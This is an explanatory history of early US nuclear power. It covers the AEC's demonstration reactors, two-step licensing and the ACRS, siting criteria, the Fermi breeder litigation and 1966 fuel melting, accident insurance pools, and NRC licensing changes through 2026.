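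The contract put some of the risk on the Consumers Public Power District, which would lose money if the fuel wore out too soon or routine maintenance cost more than expected. The AEC agreed to pay for extraordinary repairs and for fuel costs above a set rate. Hallam started up in August 1962 and closed in September 1964. Piqua, which used an organic liquid as both coolant and moderator, ran from June 1963 until January 1966, when it closed for repairs. It had not reopened when the operating contract ended in December 1967.

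Allen (1976), in *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development*, argues that the AEC did not distinguish experiments from demonstrations, and that its arrangements for running the projects sometimes conflicted with their technical aims. Hallam supports this criticism. Engineers had a great deal to learn from the plant because it was the first large one of its kind, but the contract made producing as much electricity as possible its main purpose. The AEC also placed some of its least familiar designs with small public utilities, which had the least money to deal with problems, while the better-financed Yankee group chose a design that the Navy had already tested.

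Elk River, Pathfinder and BONUS all closed within six years of starting up even though they used ordinary water, so unusual coolants do not explain all the early closures. Pathfinder and BONUS were also testing a way to heat steam further inside the reactor. Still, five of the programme's eight light-water plants were running in 1984, compared with one of the six others.

### Dresden and Indian Point

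The Commonwealth Edison group withdrew from the first round in August 1955, even though the selection board had judged its proposal favourably. It gave up its request for research aid and built its plant at Dresden, near Chicago, with private money. General Electric supplied a boiling-water reactor, in which the cooling water turns to steam in the core. Dresden began producing commercial power in June 1960, before Yankee Rowe started up.

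Consolidated Edison of New York also built its Indian Point plant, about twenty-four miles north of the centre of New York City, without joining the programme. The company's managers disliked government interference and thought private companies should pay for commercial atomic power. The AEC approved construction in May 1956, and the 265-megawatt pressurized-water reactor began operating in 1962.

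So some companies were willing to build nuclear plants with little more than legal permission. Both utilities served very large cities and could spread the cost over many more customers than a rural cooperative could.

Dresden still benefited greatly from public money. General Electric drew heavily on boiling-water research at the AEC's Argonne National Laboratory, and its engineers had gained experience at Hanford and at a naval reactor laboratory that the company ran for the government. General Electric then tested the design in a small reactor at Vallecitos in California, which in August 1957 received the first operating licence for a privately owned reactor. In February 1956, the AEC had also begun issuing permits that let companies apply for access to secret data on civilian reactors. This spared companies from repeating years of government research, whether or not they joined the programme.

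### The AEC's dilemma

Holl and colleagues describe a "Shippingport dilemma". The AEC doubted that private companies had enough money to develop nuclear power or would make the right choices about it. But the more the AEC helped, the more each project became a government project like Shippingport, which defeated the programme's purpose. If it helped less, it had less say over which reactors companies built.

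In the second round, the AEC began by offering to own the reactors and ended up hiring the manufacturers and promising one cooperative that it would lose nothing. In the third round, utilities again paid most of the cost, so the AEC had less influence over what they built. It particularly wanted a heavy-water reactor that could run on natural uranium, and a homogeneous reactor, the liquid-fuelled type it had once ranked first for long-term promise. A group of utilities in the Carolinas and Virginia built a small heavy-water plant, but no company built a homogeneous reactor. EPRI records that Westinghouse and a Pennsylvania utility considered one on their own account but never began construction.

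### What the money bought

The programme's full cost is hard to add up, because much of the aid took the form of laboratory work and waived charges. The 1957 estimates for Hallam, Elk River and Pathfinder total about $68.5 million in federal money and $42 million from utilities and manufacturers. All three plants had closed by 1968.

The AEC also spent heavily on reactors outside the programme. Shippingport cost $55 million, of which the Duquesne Light Company paid $5 million, and an experimental breeder in Idaho cost $29 million. Gillespie and colleagues calculate that power reactors took about 40 per cent of the AEC's research budget on average, though this includes military reactors. The $5 million for Yankee Rowe was small compared with the public money already spent on its design.

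In November 1962 the AEC criticised its own record, telling President Kennedy that government had paid too much attention to short-term goals and that the programmes of the 1950s had left the nuclear industry with too much capital and too little work. But it reported that light-water reactors were close to competing on cost and would need only moderate further help.

Gillespie and colleagues are more positive, concluding that the programme showed which designs were ready for the market and gave General Electric and Westinghouse the confidence to sell commercial plants. This is more convincing for Westinghouse, which built Yankee Rowe, than for General Electric, whose first large plant was Dresden. For light-water reactors, the programme mostly advanced a technology that the Navy and the AEC's laboratories had already paid to develop. Its money made more difference to the other designs, which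 utilities would probably not have built without it. Most of those plants failed early, and the AEC then concentrated on light-water reactors. But it had tried most of the alternatives in only one small plant each, often with an inexperienced operator, which was weak evidence that they could not compete.

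## How reactors were licensed in two steps

A utility needed the AEC's permission twice, once to build a reactor and once to load fuel and run it. Like much of the licensing law, this procedure came from the Communications Act of 1934, under which a broadcaster needed a construction permit for its station and then a licence to go on air. It worked for radio because an engineer could compare a finished transmitter with the approved plans. Reactor designers in 1955 were often still changing their plans, so the AEC had to decide how much it needed to know about a plant's safety before letting a company start building.

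### From application to operating licence

Before a utility filed an application in the late 1950s, its engineers had usually had many long meetings with AEC staff. The staff told them that the company was responsible for safety. The engineers had to show that a serious accident was very unlikely, and that a second line of defence would limit the harm if one happened. The staff also asked about the site's weather, ground water and earthquake history, and how many people might live nearby in future. In return, they shared recent results from the AEC's laboratories. The meetings saved time, but they were private, so outsiders could not see which problems the staff had raised.

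The most important part of the application was the hazards summary report, in which the company described the reactor and site, its operating plans and its safety equipment. The company also listed the known dangers, gave the experiments, calculations and assumptions behind its assessment of each, and estimated how much radioactive material would escape if something failed. AEC staff checked that the application was complete, and other offices looked at the company's finances, technical competence and fuel needs.

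A small group of specialists then reviewed the hazards report. In 1955 the group had a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries, though it grew to fourteen professionals within a year. It had few technical standards to apply. Walker and Wellock explain that the AEC judged each application separately because engineers knew too little to write universal standards and the agency wanted companies to try different designs. The reviewers asked the designers to describe the worst accident they could imagine and the equipment that would prevent it. If the reviewers could then think of a worse accident that was plausible, the company's analysis was inadequate. This method was weak because nobody could be sure of having thought of every possible accident.

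The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed the application separately. A hearing examiner then held a public hearing and made an initial decision, which the five commissioners could review. If the application succeeded, the company received a construction permit and a promise of government-owned fuel.

Construction usually took several years, during which AEC inspectors followed the work and the company sent in more technical information. When the plant was nearly ready, the company filed a final hazards report, and the staff and the ACRS reviewed the reactor again. The 1954 Act required the AEC to issue an operating licence if the plant matched the approved application and the rules, unless someone showed good cause to refuse.

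### Power plants with research licences

The 1954 Act created two classes of reactor licence. Commercial licences, under section 103, required a finding of "practical value". The AEC and the Joint Committee took this to mean that a type of reactor could compete on cost with other sources of energy, which none yet could. Section 104 licences were for medical and research reactors and for plants that would demonstrate practical value. The early power plants therefore ran on section 104 licences, even though they sold electricity to the public.

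Congress's instruction to keep regulation to a minimum applied to section 104 licences, so the least familiar power reactors came under the lighter of the two regimes. Congress wanted companies to experiment, though they still had to show that their plants would be safe. But the instruction had a lot of influence because there were few technical standards to weigh against it.

Most AEC leaders agreed with it. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby, a chemist, worried that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation", a remark that Walker and Wellock consider typical of the agency. Chairman Lewis Strauss opposed licensing the people who operated reactors. He told the Joint Committee in May 1954 that plant managers should answer for their own staff. Congressman Carl Hinshaw replied that the work could be dangerous and that the AEC should test operators' knowledge first, and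 Congress kept the requirement.

In April 1955, after industry groups had also objected, Strauss raised the idea of asking for the rule's repeal. Harold Price, the lawyer in charge of the AEC's licensing work, advised against it. He pointed out that the rule would immediately affect only four people, who ran a research reactor at North Carolina State College.

### The conditional permit

Price's staff wrote the main licensing rules in 1955 and early 1956. They soon found that companies could not produce a complete hazards report before construction. Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, told the Joint Committee that designers were still running experiments and that the results might require extensive changes.

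The AEC therefore allowed itself to issue a conditional construction permit. The company had to give "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the reactor at the chosen site without undue risk to the public, and that it would supply the missing information later. In 1956 Fields thought all the power plants in the demonstration programme would probably need conditional permits.

The AEC had good reason to grant conditional permits before a design was final. In 1957 Rogers McCullough, the chairman of the ACRS, listed things engineers did not know, such as how metals would behave under stress in a reactor, how water would react with uranium and zirconium, and how to clean up a large area after an accident. Laboratories could answer some of these questions, but others needed experience with working reactors. Insisting on a final design first would have favoured the few types of reactor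 that engineers already understood. A conditional permit let research and construction go on together. It also gave the company a strong reason to finish its safety work, because the company could not run the plant until that work was done.

The main objection to two-step licensing is that the AEC would find it hard to refuse the second licence. By then the utility would have spent millions of dollars on a plant that was useless without it. A design change that cost little before construction could be very expensive afterwards, and nobody could move a reactor that turned out to be too close to a town. The staff would know all this when they reviewed the final report. AEC officials liked the conditional permit partly because it gave a company some assurance that an operating licence would follow, but the stronger that assurance was, the less free the AEC was to refuse the licence.

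According to Walker and Wellock, officials knew that people could reasonably object to building reactors before every safety question was settled, but saw no alternative, given the state of the technology and the commitment to develop it quickly. The state of the technology is a convincing reason, but the commitment to speed was a political choice. The AEC could have required companies to build the first reactor of each unfamiliar type at a remote site, as the government did with many of its own. That would have reduced the possible harm from a mistake, though utilities would have had less use for the plants.

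### How the ACRS got its place in law

The ACRS was older than private nuclear power. In June 1947 the AEC set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller to advise it on the dangers of government reactors. The method of imagining the worst accident came from this committee. Its first engineer thought safeguards should rest on experience, though almost no experience existed yet, and he resigned after one meeting. Some of Teller's friends called the group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". In 1950 the AEC added a second committee to consider where reactors should be built, and in July 1953 it merged the two to form the ACRS.

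Private reactors brought the committee's part-time members much more work. The committee held about twenty full meetings between 1947 and 1953, and seven more between the spring of 1954 and April 1955. The AEC created its own hazards staff to share the work and later hired McCullough to help direct it. From late summer 1956 to mid-1957, he held that job while chairing the ACRS. Some committee members worried that this gave him a leading role in two reviews that were supposed to be independent.

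The public could see very little of either review. The AEC opened a reading room in Washington in 1956, but treated the staff's safety analyses and the ACRS reports as internal documents. Anyone could ask for a hearing within thirty days after the AEC issued a permit, but they had little information to base a request on.

Senator Clinton Anderson set out to change this in 1956, after the AEC approved the Fermi breeder reactor despite doubts in the ACRS report. When he asked for the committee's reports, Strauss argued they were privileged advice within the executive branch. Price said they were the work of "technical men for the use of technical men" and would not help the public. Commissioner Harold Vance thought keeping them secret would leave people with only the AEC's word that a reactor was safe. The AEC made an exception and gave Anderson the reports he wanted. In December it also agreed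 to publish a notice and a staff analysis before issuing a permit, so that people had time to request a hearing.

In March 1957 Anderson introduced a bill to put these changes into law. It would make the ACRS a permanent body of fifteen members, have it review every power and test reactor, and make its reports public. The bill also required a public hearing on every application. Fields warned that hearings would cause delay and that committee members might be less frank in public. But Anderson attached his proposals to an accident-insurance bill that the AEC badly wanted, and the agency accepted them. President Eisenhower signed the combined bill on 2 September 1957.

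Congressman Chet Holifield tried to go further by forbidding the AEC to license a reactor that the ACRS opposed. The House rejected his amendment overwhelmingly, so the commissioners could still overrule the committee, though no longer in secret.

The compulsory hearings worked less well, because examiners who were not technical specialists had to decide technical questions. At a Joint Committee session in June 1961, Commissioner Loren Olson admitted that the AEC had given its examiner an assistant with technical training. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, asked half-jokingly why it did not add another and call them a board. Olson liked the idea, and in August 1962 Congress authorised three-member licensing boards that included technical experts. It also limited compulsory hearings to the construction permit, so the AEC could issue an operating licence after thirty days' notice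 if nobody asked for a hearing. This made the process quicker, but the only guaranteed hearing now came before construction, when the company knew least about its final design.

### From distance to containment

Much of the ACRS's work concerned where to put reactors. Utilities wanted them near cities to save on transmission lines. The early government reactors had no containment, the strong, sealed building that keeps radioactive material in after an accident, and relied on distance instead. By 1948 Teller's committee had worked out a formula for the area around a reactor where nobody should live:

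Radius in miles = 0.01 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)

Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces, about three times its electrical output. A small reactor producing 10 megawatts of heat needed a radius of one mile, and one generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity needed about seventeen miles. The committee assumed that half the fission products would escape and that someone at the boundary would receive an extremely severe dose of radiation.

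In the early 1950s General Electric enclosed a naval test reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel shell. Most later power reactors had some form of containment, and the AEC began to accept sites much closer to towns. Libby assured one senator in 1956 that good containment could make a site near a densely populated area acceptable.

The Elk River plant showed how uncertain these judgments were. In 1958 the company calculated that, after a meltdown, a person who stayed at the site boundary for eight hours could receive a radiation dose of 4,800 rems to the thyroid gland. Reviewers later set a limit of 300 rems for this kind of exposure. The AEC staff and the ACRS agreed that accepting such a dose might set far too lax a standard, but they approved the site on condition that the containment met its specified leakage rate and the company acquired more land. The ACRS admitted that it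 was relaxing its earlier practice.

The commissioners wanted clearer rules. In 1959 the AEC proposed minimum distances, but utilities and manufacturers objected that fixed numbers would soon be out of date, and the agency withdrew them. Then officials in Jamestown, New York, complained that the AEC had turned down their site because of requirements that did not exist when they first discussed it. The Joint Committee pressed the AEC to put its criteria in writing.

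Clifford Beck, the head of the AEC's hazards staff, based the new criteria on a "maximum credible accident". For a light-water reactor this meant that a large pipe broke, the coolant escaped and the fuel melted, but the containment held. Beck's staff estimated how much radioactive material would leak out and used the result to set three distances:

- **Exclusion area:** the reactor's owner had to control this land. A person at its edge should receive no more than 25 rems to the whole body or 300 to the thyroid in the first two hours.
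- **Low population zone:** a person at its outer edge should stay within the same limits for the whole accident.
- **Population centre distance:** the nearest town of more than 25,000 people had to be at least one and a third times as far away as the edge of the low population zone.

The third distance allowed for an accident in which the containment failed. The multiplier was arbitrary, and so was the thyroid limit, since experts had not agreed on a safe emergency dose. The ACRS worried that precise figures would give the public a false sense of certainty, and persuaded Beck to present the criteria as a guide. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, wanted more weight on engineering and less on distance. The AEC copied whole sections of the Forum's redraft into the final version, which it published on 1 June 1962.

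The table compares three plants with the old formula and the new criteria. Distances are in miles.

| Plant | Thermal power (megawatts) | Exclusion radius, 1948 formula | Exclusion radius, 1962 criteria | Actual exclusion radius | Population centre distance, 1962 criteria | Actual distance to population centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden | 630 | 7.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 14 |
| Indian Point | 585 | 7.6 | 0.48 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 17 |
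| Elk River | 58 | 2.4 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 2.0 | 20 |

Indian Point's exclusion distance was shorter than the new criteria called for, but the AEC thought the plant's double containment made up for this. The close match at the other two plants is weak evidence that the criteria were right, because Beck's staff had meant to describe the AEC's existing practice. The criteria did make the agency's reasoning visible, so critics could challenge specific assumptions. The most important assumption was that the containment would hold after a meltdown, which had not yet been tested at any power reactor.

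### A single licence

The AEC's successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), created an alternative in 1989. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes the old rules, known as Part 50, as a two-step process and the 1989 rules, Part 52, as a one-step process. Under Part 52, a company can apply for a combined licence to build and operate a plant, but it must settle the main design and safety questions before construction. The licence lists the inspections and tests the finished plant must pass, and the NRC still checks the results before the company loads fuel.

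This approach answers much of the objection to the conditional permit, because the regulator makes its main safety decision before the company has spent most of its money. But it requires a nearly complete design, which few companies had in the 1950s.

In February 2012 the NRC issued the first combined licences, for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC allowed the first reactor to load fuel in August 2022, and the second entered service in April 2024, about seven years late. The owners had to request many licence amendments as they worked out construction details. The combined licence spared them a second full safety review, but it did not prevent delays.

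Companies with less familiar designs can still use the two-step route. Kairos Power did so for a molten-salt-cooled test reactor in Tennessee, and received a construction permit in December 2023.

### The rules in late 2026

A third route, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), an industry association. The older rules are largely about light-water reactors, while Part 53 is meant to suit any type. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) calls it less prescriptive and notes that companies can choose whether to use it. Developers can complete licensing in stages, according to the NRC. This could again help companies whose designs are unfinished, but how safe it is will depend on how much the NRC requires before construction begins.

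The NRC is also rewriting its other rules under Executive Order 14300, which President Donald Trump signed in May 2025 to speed up licensing. In October 2026 it finalised a rule that lets companies support a commercial application with test data from reactors built under Energy Department or War Department programmes. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Data from a working reactor can be better evidence than the paper studies of the 1950s if the commercial plant is similar enough.

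Other changes were still proposals that summer and autumn. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a 553-page proposal in July. In September the NRC proposed further changes for new and existing plants, including more flexible control-room staffing and less routine reporting, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026).

On 12 November the NRC announced a final rule on the ACRS. The committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. The rule should save time on designs the experts have already examined, but someone will have to decide which issues are important enough for the committee before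 its members have studied them.

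## The Fermi breeder reactor case

The first serious test of the conditional permit was a fast breeder reactor on the shore of Lake Erie. In August 1956 the AEC let a private company start building it, two months after the ACRS advised that nobody knew enough to be sure the reactor could run safely there. Three labour unions challenged the permit, and the dispute went to the Supreme Court. The reactor started up in 1963, and some of its fuel melted in 1966.

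### A big step from a small reactor

Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison set up two organisations for the project. Atomic Power Development Associates, a group of forty-two utilities, manufacturers and engineering firms, did the design and research. The Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC) would build, own and run the plant. Cisler headed both and brought in the physicist Hans Bethe as a consultant. The company named the plant after Enrico Fermi, whose team had achieved the first controlled chain reaction.

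PRDC planned to generate 100 megawatts of electricity. A blanket of uranium 238 around the enriched core would breed plutonium, so the reactor would make about 1.2 times as much fissionable material as it used. Liquid sodium would carry the heat away. It does this very well without high pressure, but it can burn or explode if it touches air or water. The designers therefore put a second sodium circuit between the radioactive sodium in the reactor and the water in the steam generators.

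The site, at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, was about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. Only 1,800 people lived within five miles, but two million lived within thirty.

Engineers had little experience to draw on. The AEC's small Experimental Breeder Reactor-I (EBR-I) in Idaho had shown that breeding was possible, but it also had a worrying instability. In a stable reactor the chain reaction slows down as the core gets hotter, but under some conditions EBR-I's sped up. On 29 November 1955 scientists cut the coolant flow and raised the power to study the instability, knowing that the core might melt. When it was time to stop, the operator misunderstood the chief scientist and lowered the control rods with a slow motor. The scientist hit the fast shutdown control, but part of the core had melted. The incident took about two seconds. Later analysis attributed the faster reaction to fuel rods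 that bent as they heated up.

### The ACRS letter

An ACRS subcommittee led by the Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks had been discussing the design with PRDC since March 1955. A year later the company's physicist Wayne Jens described three hypothetical accidents to the subcommittee. In one, the sodium boiled away and the blanket squeezed the core together, releasing as much energy as five tons of TNT. Jens had not yet calculated the energy of the other two, and the subcommittee said it could not judge the reactor without more study.

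The full committee sent its advice to the AEC on 6 June 1956. Mazuzan and Walker report that the committee knew of no facts showing that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach, but found "insufficient information" to give assurance that it would be safe. It called the plant a greater step beyond existing knowledge than any other industrial reactor of similar power. It doubted that the safety questions would be answered before the company's intended startup in 1959 or 1960 unless the AEC expanded its own research, and it could not promise answers even with that research.

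The committee wanted proof that the EBR-I instability could not occur in the new design. It also wanted experiments on whether melted fuel could fall together, restart the chain reaction and break the containment. And it urged the AEC to put more effort into EBR-II, a larger experimental breeder that could serve as a prototype.

Brooks, one of the more optimistic members, expected research to settle the questions about instability. But in a follow-up letter he made a more general argument for a prototype. He wrote that new technologies always produced "serious surprises", many of them from details that looked trivial. A prototype might reveal problems that engineers had not thought to investigate by experiment. He thought the ACRS should take the most cautious view of the danger and let the AEC decide how much risk the national programme justified.

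### How the AEC handled it

PRDC had already chosen 8 August for its ground-breaking ceremony. On 28 June Clarence Cannon, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, accused Lewis Strauss of making too little progress with private reactors. Strauss replied that he had been invited to the ceremony and would go, although his agency had not yet decided on the permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray read the ACRS's conclusions aloud at the same hearings to argue for more research money. He also went to Senator Clinton Anderson because, by Anderson's account, he feared that the AEC would ignore the warning.

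The AEC asked Anderson's committee to keep the letter "administratively confidential", and Anderson sent it back. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy, though Harold Price, its licensing chief, had given one to PRDC in mid-June. The commissioners learned of this that autumn and released the letter in October. Price had argued for secrecy because the letter would mislead people who had not followed the discussions behind it. The AEC could have addressed that concern by publishing an explanation with the letter, and the concern hardly justified showing it to the applicant but not to the state where the reactor would stand.

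In July PRDC promised to carry out many of the experiments the ACRS wanted. Price told the commissioners on 1 August that everyone agreed on what the safety problems were and disagreed only about how likely they were to be solved. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit in these circumstances, but he thought the chances of success were very good and did not want to delay an important programme. He, Strauss and Willard Libby voted for a conditional permit. Murray voted against it after Rogers McCullough, the ACRS chairman, told him he had not changed his view of the letter. The AEC issued the permit on 4 August.

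A week later, McCullough told his colleagues that the AEC had not gone against their advice, though people often describe the case as the AEC overruling its experts. He said it had tied its research programme to the project. The letter had mostly concerned whether the reactor could operate safely, and Brooks said he did not know whether the AEC should allow construction. The commissioners had a defensible case for the permit, but they damaged it by hiding the advice and letting Strauss appear to have decided in advance.

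### The unions go to the AEC

On 31 August the United Automobile Workers and the electrical workers' and paperworkers' unions asked the AEC to hold a hearing and suspend the permit. They had political reasons as well as safety ones. The Gore-Holifield bill had just failed, and Anderson and Congressman Chet Holifield saw a chance to embarrass the Republicans. Anderson suggested to Walter Reuther, the head of the auto workers, that his union intervene. One of Reuther's staff argued in a memo that the case would show that only the government could cope with such technology. In public Reuther said that his union would support a privately built reactor if it was safe. The unions' motives do not weaken their argument much, since its main evidence came from the AEC's own advisers.

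Their lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, argued that the AEC had not met its own test for a conditional permit. He said it lacked "reasonable assurance" that the reactor could operate safely at the site, and had assurance only that research might later provide it. He also argued that a heavy investment in the plant would create irresistible pressure to let it run, so the AEC had to make its safety finding before construction, and that finding had to be as firm as the one for an operating licence.

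The AEC granted a hearing but refused to stop construction. The hearing ran from January to August 1957, and for the first time leading experts discussed a reactor's safety in public. Bethe testified that small, controlled variations in power would reveal an instability long before it became dangerous. Manson Benedict, a more cautious ACRS member, agreed that such tests could work, but did not want to try them on the PRDC reactor until scientists knew what had gone wrong in EBR-I. Sigal asked four other ACRS members whether they still agreed with the 1956 letter, and all of them did, though they said research had progressed.

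The AEC took some steps to make the hearing fair. It assigned the case to separate staff who could not advise the commissioners, and it fully or partly declassified fifty-eight of the seventy-three documents the unions had asked for. But Price warned the agency's consultants that testifying voluntarily might break conflict-of-interest laws, and no atomic expert volunteered for the unions. Midway through the hearing, the AEC announced a contract giving PRDC up to $4.45 million in research help and free use of fuel. The Joint Committee refused to authorise the money and put $1.5 million into general breeder research instead.

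The AEC upheld the permit in December 1958 and again, after the unions objected, in May 1959. By then construction had continued for almost three years, and Vance was the only commissioner still on the case who had voted for the permit in 1956. In its final decision, the AEC conceded that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a serious release. But it found reasonable assurance of safety "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit", a phrase that was not in the December decision.

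### The courts disagree

The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the permit on 10 June 1960 by two votes to one. In *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States* (1960), Judge Henry Edgerton held that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation. He concluded from the added phrase that it had not. Because harm on this scale was possible, he thought any doubt about what the law required should be settled in favour of safety. He also feared that pressure to run a finished plant, which PRDC expected to cost about $44 million, "may be irresistible". He ruled that the AEC needed compelling reasons to allow a reactor near so many people.

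Judge Warren Burger dissented. He could not believe that commissioners under oath would approve a dangerous reactor to rescue investors who had known they were gambling. If PRDC ended up with a useless plant, he wrote, that would simply be an unproductive step in research.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice William Brennan began with the 1954 Act, under which a company needed permission first to build a reactor and then to run it. The second step required more information from the company and new findings by the AEC. Industry witnesses had complained in 1954 that a company might build a reactor and then be refused permission to run it, but Congress had left the bill unchanged. The AEC's own rule also required less at the first step, when the finding concerned a reactor of the "general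 type" proposed, than at the second, when it concerned the final design. Brennan thought this made sense because engineers might solve problems during construction. He found nothing in the law that required compelling reasons for the choice of site.

Two of Brennan's other arguments were weaker. One was that Congress had known about the AEC's practice for years and had accepted it by not objecting, but Anderson had told the government's lawyer, Archibald Cox, that the Joint Committee had held back only because the case was in court. The other concerned a 1954 Senate exchange. Senator Hubert Humphrey had wanted to amend the bill so that a company could not invest heavily in a reactor before the AEC had decided whether to license it. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper assured him that a permit and a licence were already "equivalent", and Humphrey withdrew his amendment. Brennan took them to be discussing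 only notices and hearings, but Humphrey had clearly said that he was worried about the money.

Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, relied on that exchange in his dissent. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He added that no agency wanted to be responsible for a white elephant, so the AEC would have reasons to approve the plant even if it did not care about the investors.

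Brennan answered that the law barred the AEC from considering the investment and that PRDC had accepted the risk of losing everything. Before the reactor could run, the company would have to file a full hazards report, the ACRS would have to report publicly, and the unions could demand a hearing and go back to court. The AEC would then let the reactor reach full power only in stages. The Court did not decide whether the reactor was safe, and it would not assume that these protections would fail.

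### What happened to the protections

Some of the protections Brennan listed existed because the AEC had handled this case so badly. It issued the permit in 1956 without publishing the ACRS's advice or holding a hearing. The 1957 reforms made both mandatory.

The AEC proceeded in stages, as Brennan had expected. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1962), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) approved operation at only one megawatt of heat, because equipment needed for high power was still missing. The chain reaction started in August 1963. The ACRS approved 200 megawatts of heat in November 1964, and the AEC issued a licence for that level in December 1965, at least five years after PRDC had hoped to start up. This slow pace is hard to reconcile with the idea that money already spent would make the AEC rush.

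But it does not refute Douglas. The AEC did license the reactor, as Edgerton had thought highly probable, and it is hard for an outsider to tell a licence granted on good evidence from one granted under pressure. A test of Douglas's argument would need a finished plant that the ACRS considered unsafe, and the committee supported this one at each stage. The timing of the court case also supports his argument. PRDC had filled the main cooling system with sodium in December 1960, six months before the Supreme Court ruled, so the judges too were ruling on a plant on which the company had already spent heavily.

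### The fuel melts

On 5 October 1966, operators were slowly raising the reactor's power after moving some fuel assemblies to investigate unusual temperatures. *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work on the Enrico Fermi Reactor* (Tashimo, 1970) reports that the operators noticed that the control rods were further out than normal for 31 megawatts of heat and that several fuel assemblies were too hot. A detector also picked up a small amount of fission products. The operators shut the reactor down by hand.

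Investigators found that a zirconium plate had come loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium. *Meltdown Proof*, by the advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that two fuel assemblies lost about 97 per cent of their flow, and that about 40 per cent of one and 25 per cent of the other melted. It also puts the reactor at half power, but the reactor had reached that level in July, and Tashimo gives a figure of about a sixth of full power for the accident. *Fermi*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history of the plant, records no abnormal release to the environment.

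The plate was itself a safety device, which PRDC had installed in 1959 on a cone-shaped guide below the core to limit the damage if the reactor lost all its coolant (Touran 2022). Touran concludes that designers should make coolant inlets hard to block, keep breakable parts out of the core and install instruments that detect a blockage early. These were faults in the design of this reactor, and a blocked inlet could damage other types as well, so the accident is weak evidence about whether breeders in general were a bad idea.

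The accident provides even less evidence about the specific fears in the 1956 letter. The EBR-I instability did not cause it, and the melted fuel did not restart the chain reaction or break the containment. But Brooks had been right that small details could cause surprises. A prototype might have revealed this one, though only if it had included the plate, which the designers added three years after the permit.

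For the same reason, the stricter finding that Edgerton and Douglas wanted before construction would probably not have prevented the accident. The AEC could not have examined a part that was not yet in the design. It missed the danger in its review before full-power operation, which Brennan had relied on to protect the public. The plate was in place by then, and the AEC had all the time it needed.

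The harmless outcome also does not prove that the site was acceptable. The accident damaged two assemblies while the reactor was at low power, a much milder test than the accidents the ACRS had asked about. A remote site would have put far fewer people at risk in a worse accident, though it would not have prevented the damage to PRDC's fuel.

PRDC removed the remaining zirconium plates, fitted guards to the inlets and added equipment to detect faults. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed in its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) that the reactor could return to 200 megawatts of heat for a demonstration expected to last about six months. It added that longer operation as a fuel-testing reactor, or a different type of fuel, might call for a broader review. The reactor restarted three years and nine months after the accident. By 1972 its fuel was nearing the limit of its use, and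 that November PRDC decided to close the plant for good.

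## Accident insurance and the Price-Anderson indemnity

If the Fermi reactor had spread fission products over Detroit or Toledo, damage claims could have far exceeded what its owner could pay. In the mid-1950s, no insurer would cover more than a small part of what a reactor accident might cost. Congress responded in September 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, named after Congressman Melvin Price and Senator Clinton Anderson. The act promised up to $500 million of government money for the victims of an accident and capped the amount the nuclear industry could owe them. Supporters presented this as temporary help for a new industry, but Congress has since extended it to the end of 2065.

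### Why insurers held back

Before the 1954 Act, the government owned every reactor and carried its own risks. A private owner would not have that protection, and the Act even required it to free the government from responsibility for damage caused by government-owned fuel. At the hearings on the Act, Francis McCune of General Electric warned that a major accident could cost more than the total assets of the company responsible, or of its insurer.

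Private reactors were hard to insure because only a few were planned, most of them of different designs, and nobody had a record of serious accidents to base a price on. An insurer can cover houses against fire because there are millions of them, past fires show how often they burn, and one fire cannot ruin the company. In March 1955 the AEC gave ten insurance executives security clearances so they could study its files. The executives reported in June that a catastrophe was unlikely but could be worse than anything known in industry. They worried most about harm outside the plant, because one accident could produce claims under many policies at once, for example from workers in nearby factories and the insurers of contaminated buildings.

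The AEC's own experts could offer little reassurance. Rogers McCullough, the chairman of the ACRS, told the Joint Committee in May 1956 that there were not yet any standards for judging reactors. He said continued safety would depend on careful design and skilful operation, among other things, and on "a good deal of luck".

### The three pools

Since no company would take the risk alone, the executives invited every American insurer to share it. By May 1956, according to Mazuzan and Walker, the executives had organised three pools. Shareholder-owned companies formed the Nuclear Energy Property Insurance Association, which covered damage to the plants, and the Nuclear Energy Liability Insurance Association, which covered harm to other people and their property. Each member had to put up at least $25,000. Companies owned by their policyholders formed the Mutual Atomic Energy Insurance Pool,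 which covered both kinds of loss.

The two shareholder-owned pools expected to offer about $50 million per plant and the mutual pool $11 million to $15 million, for a total of $60 million to $65 million. Insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million.

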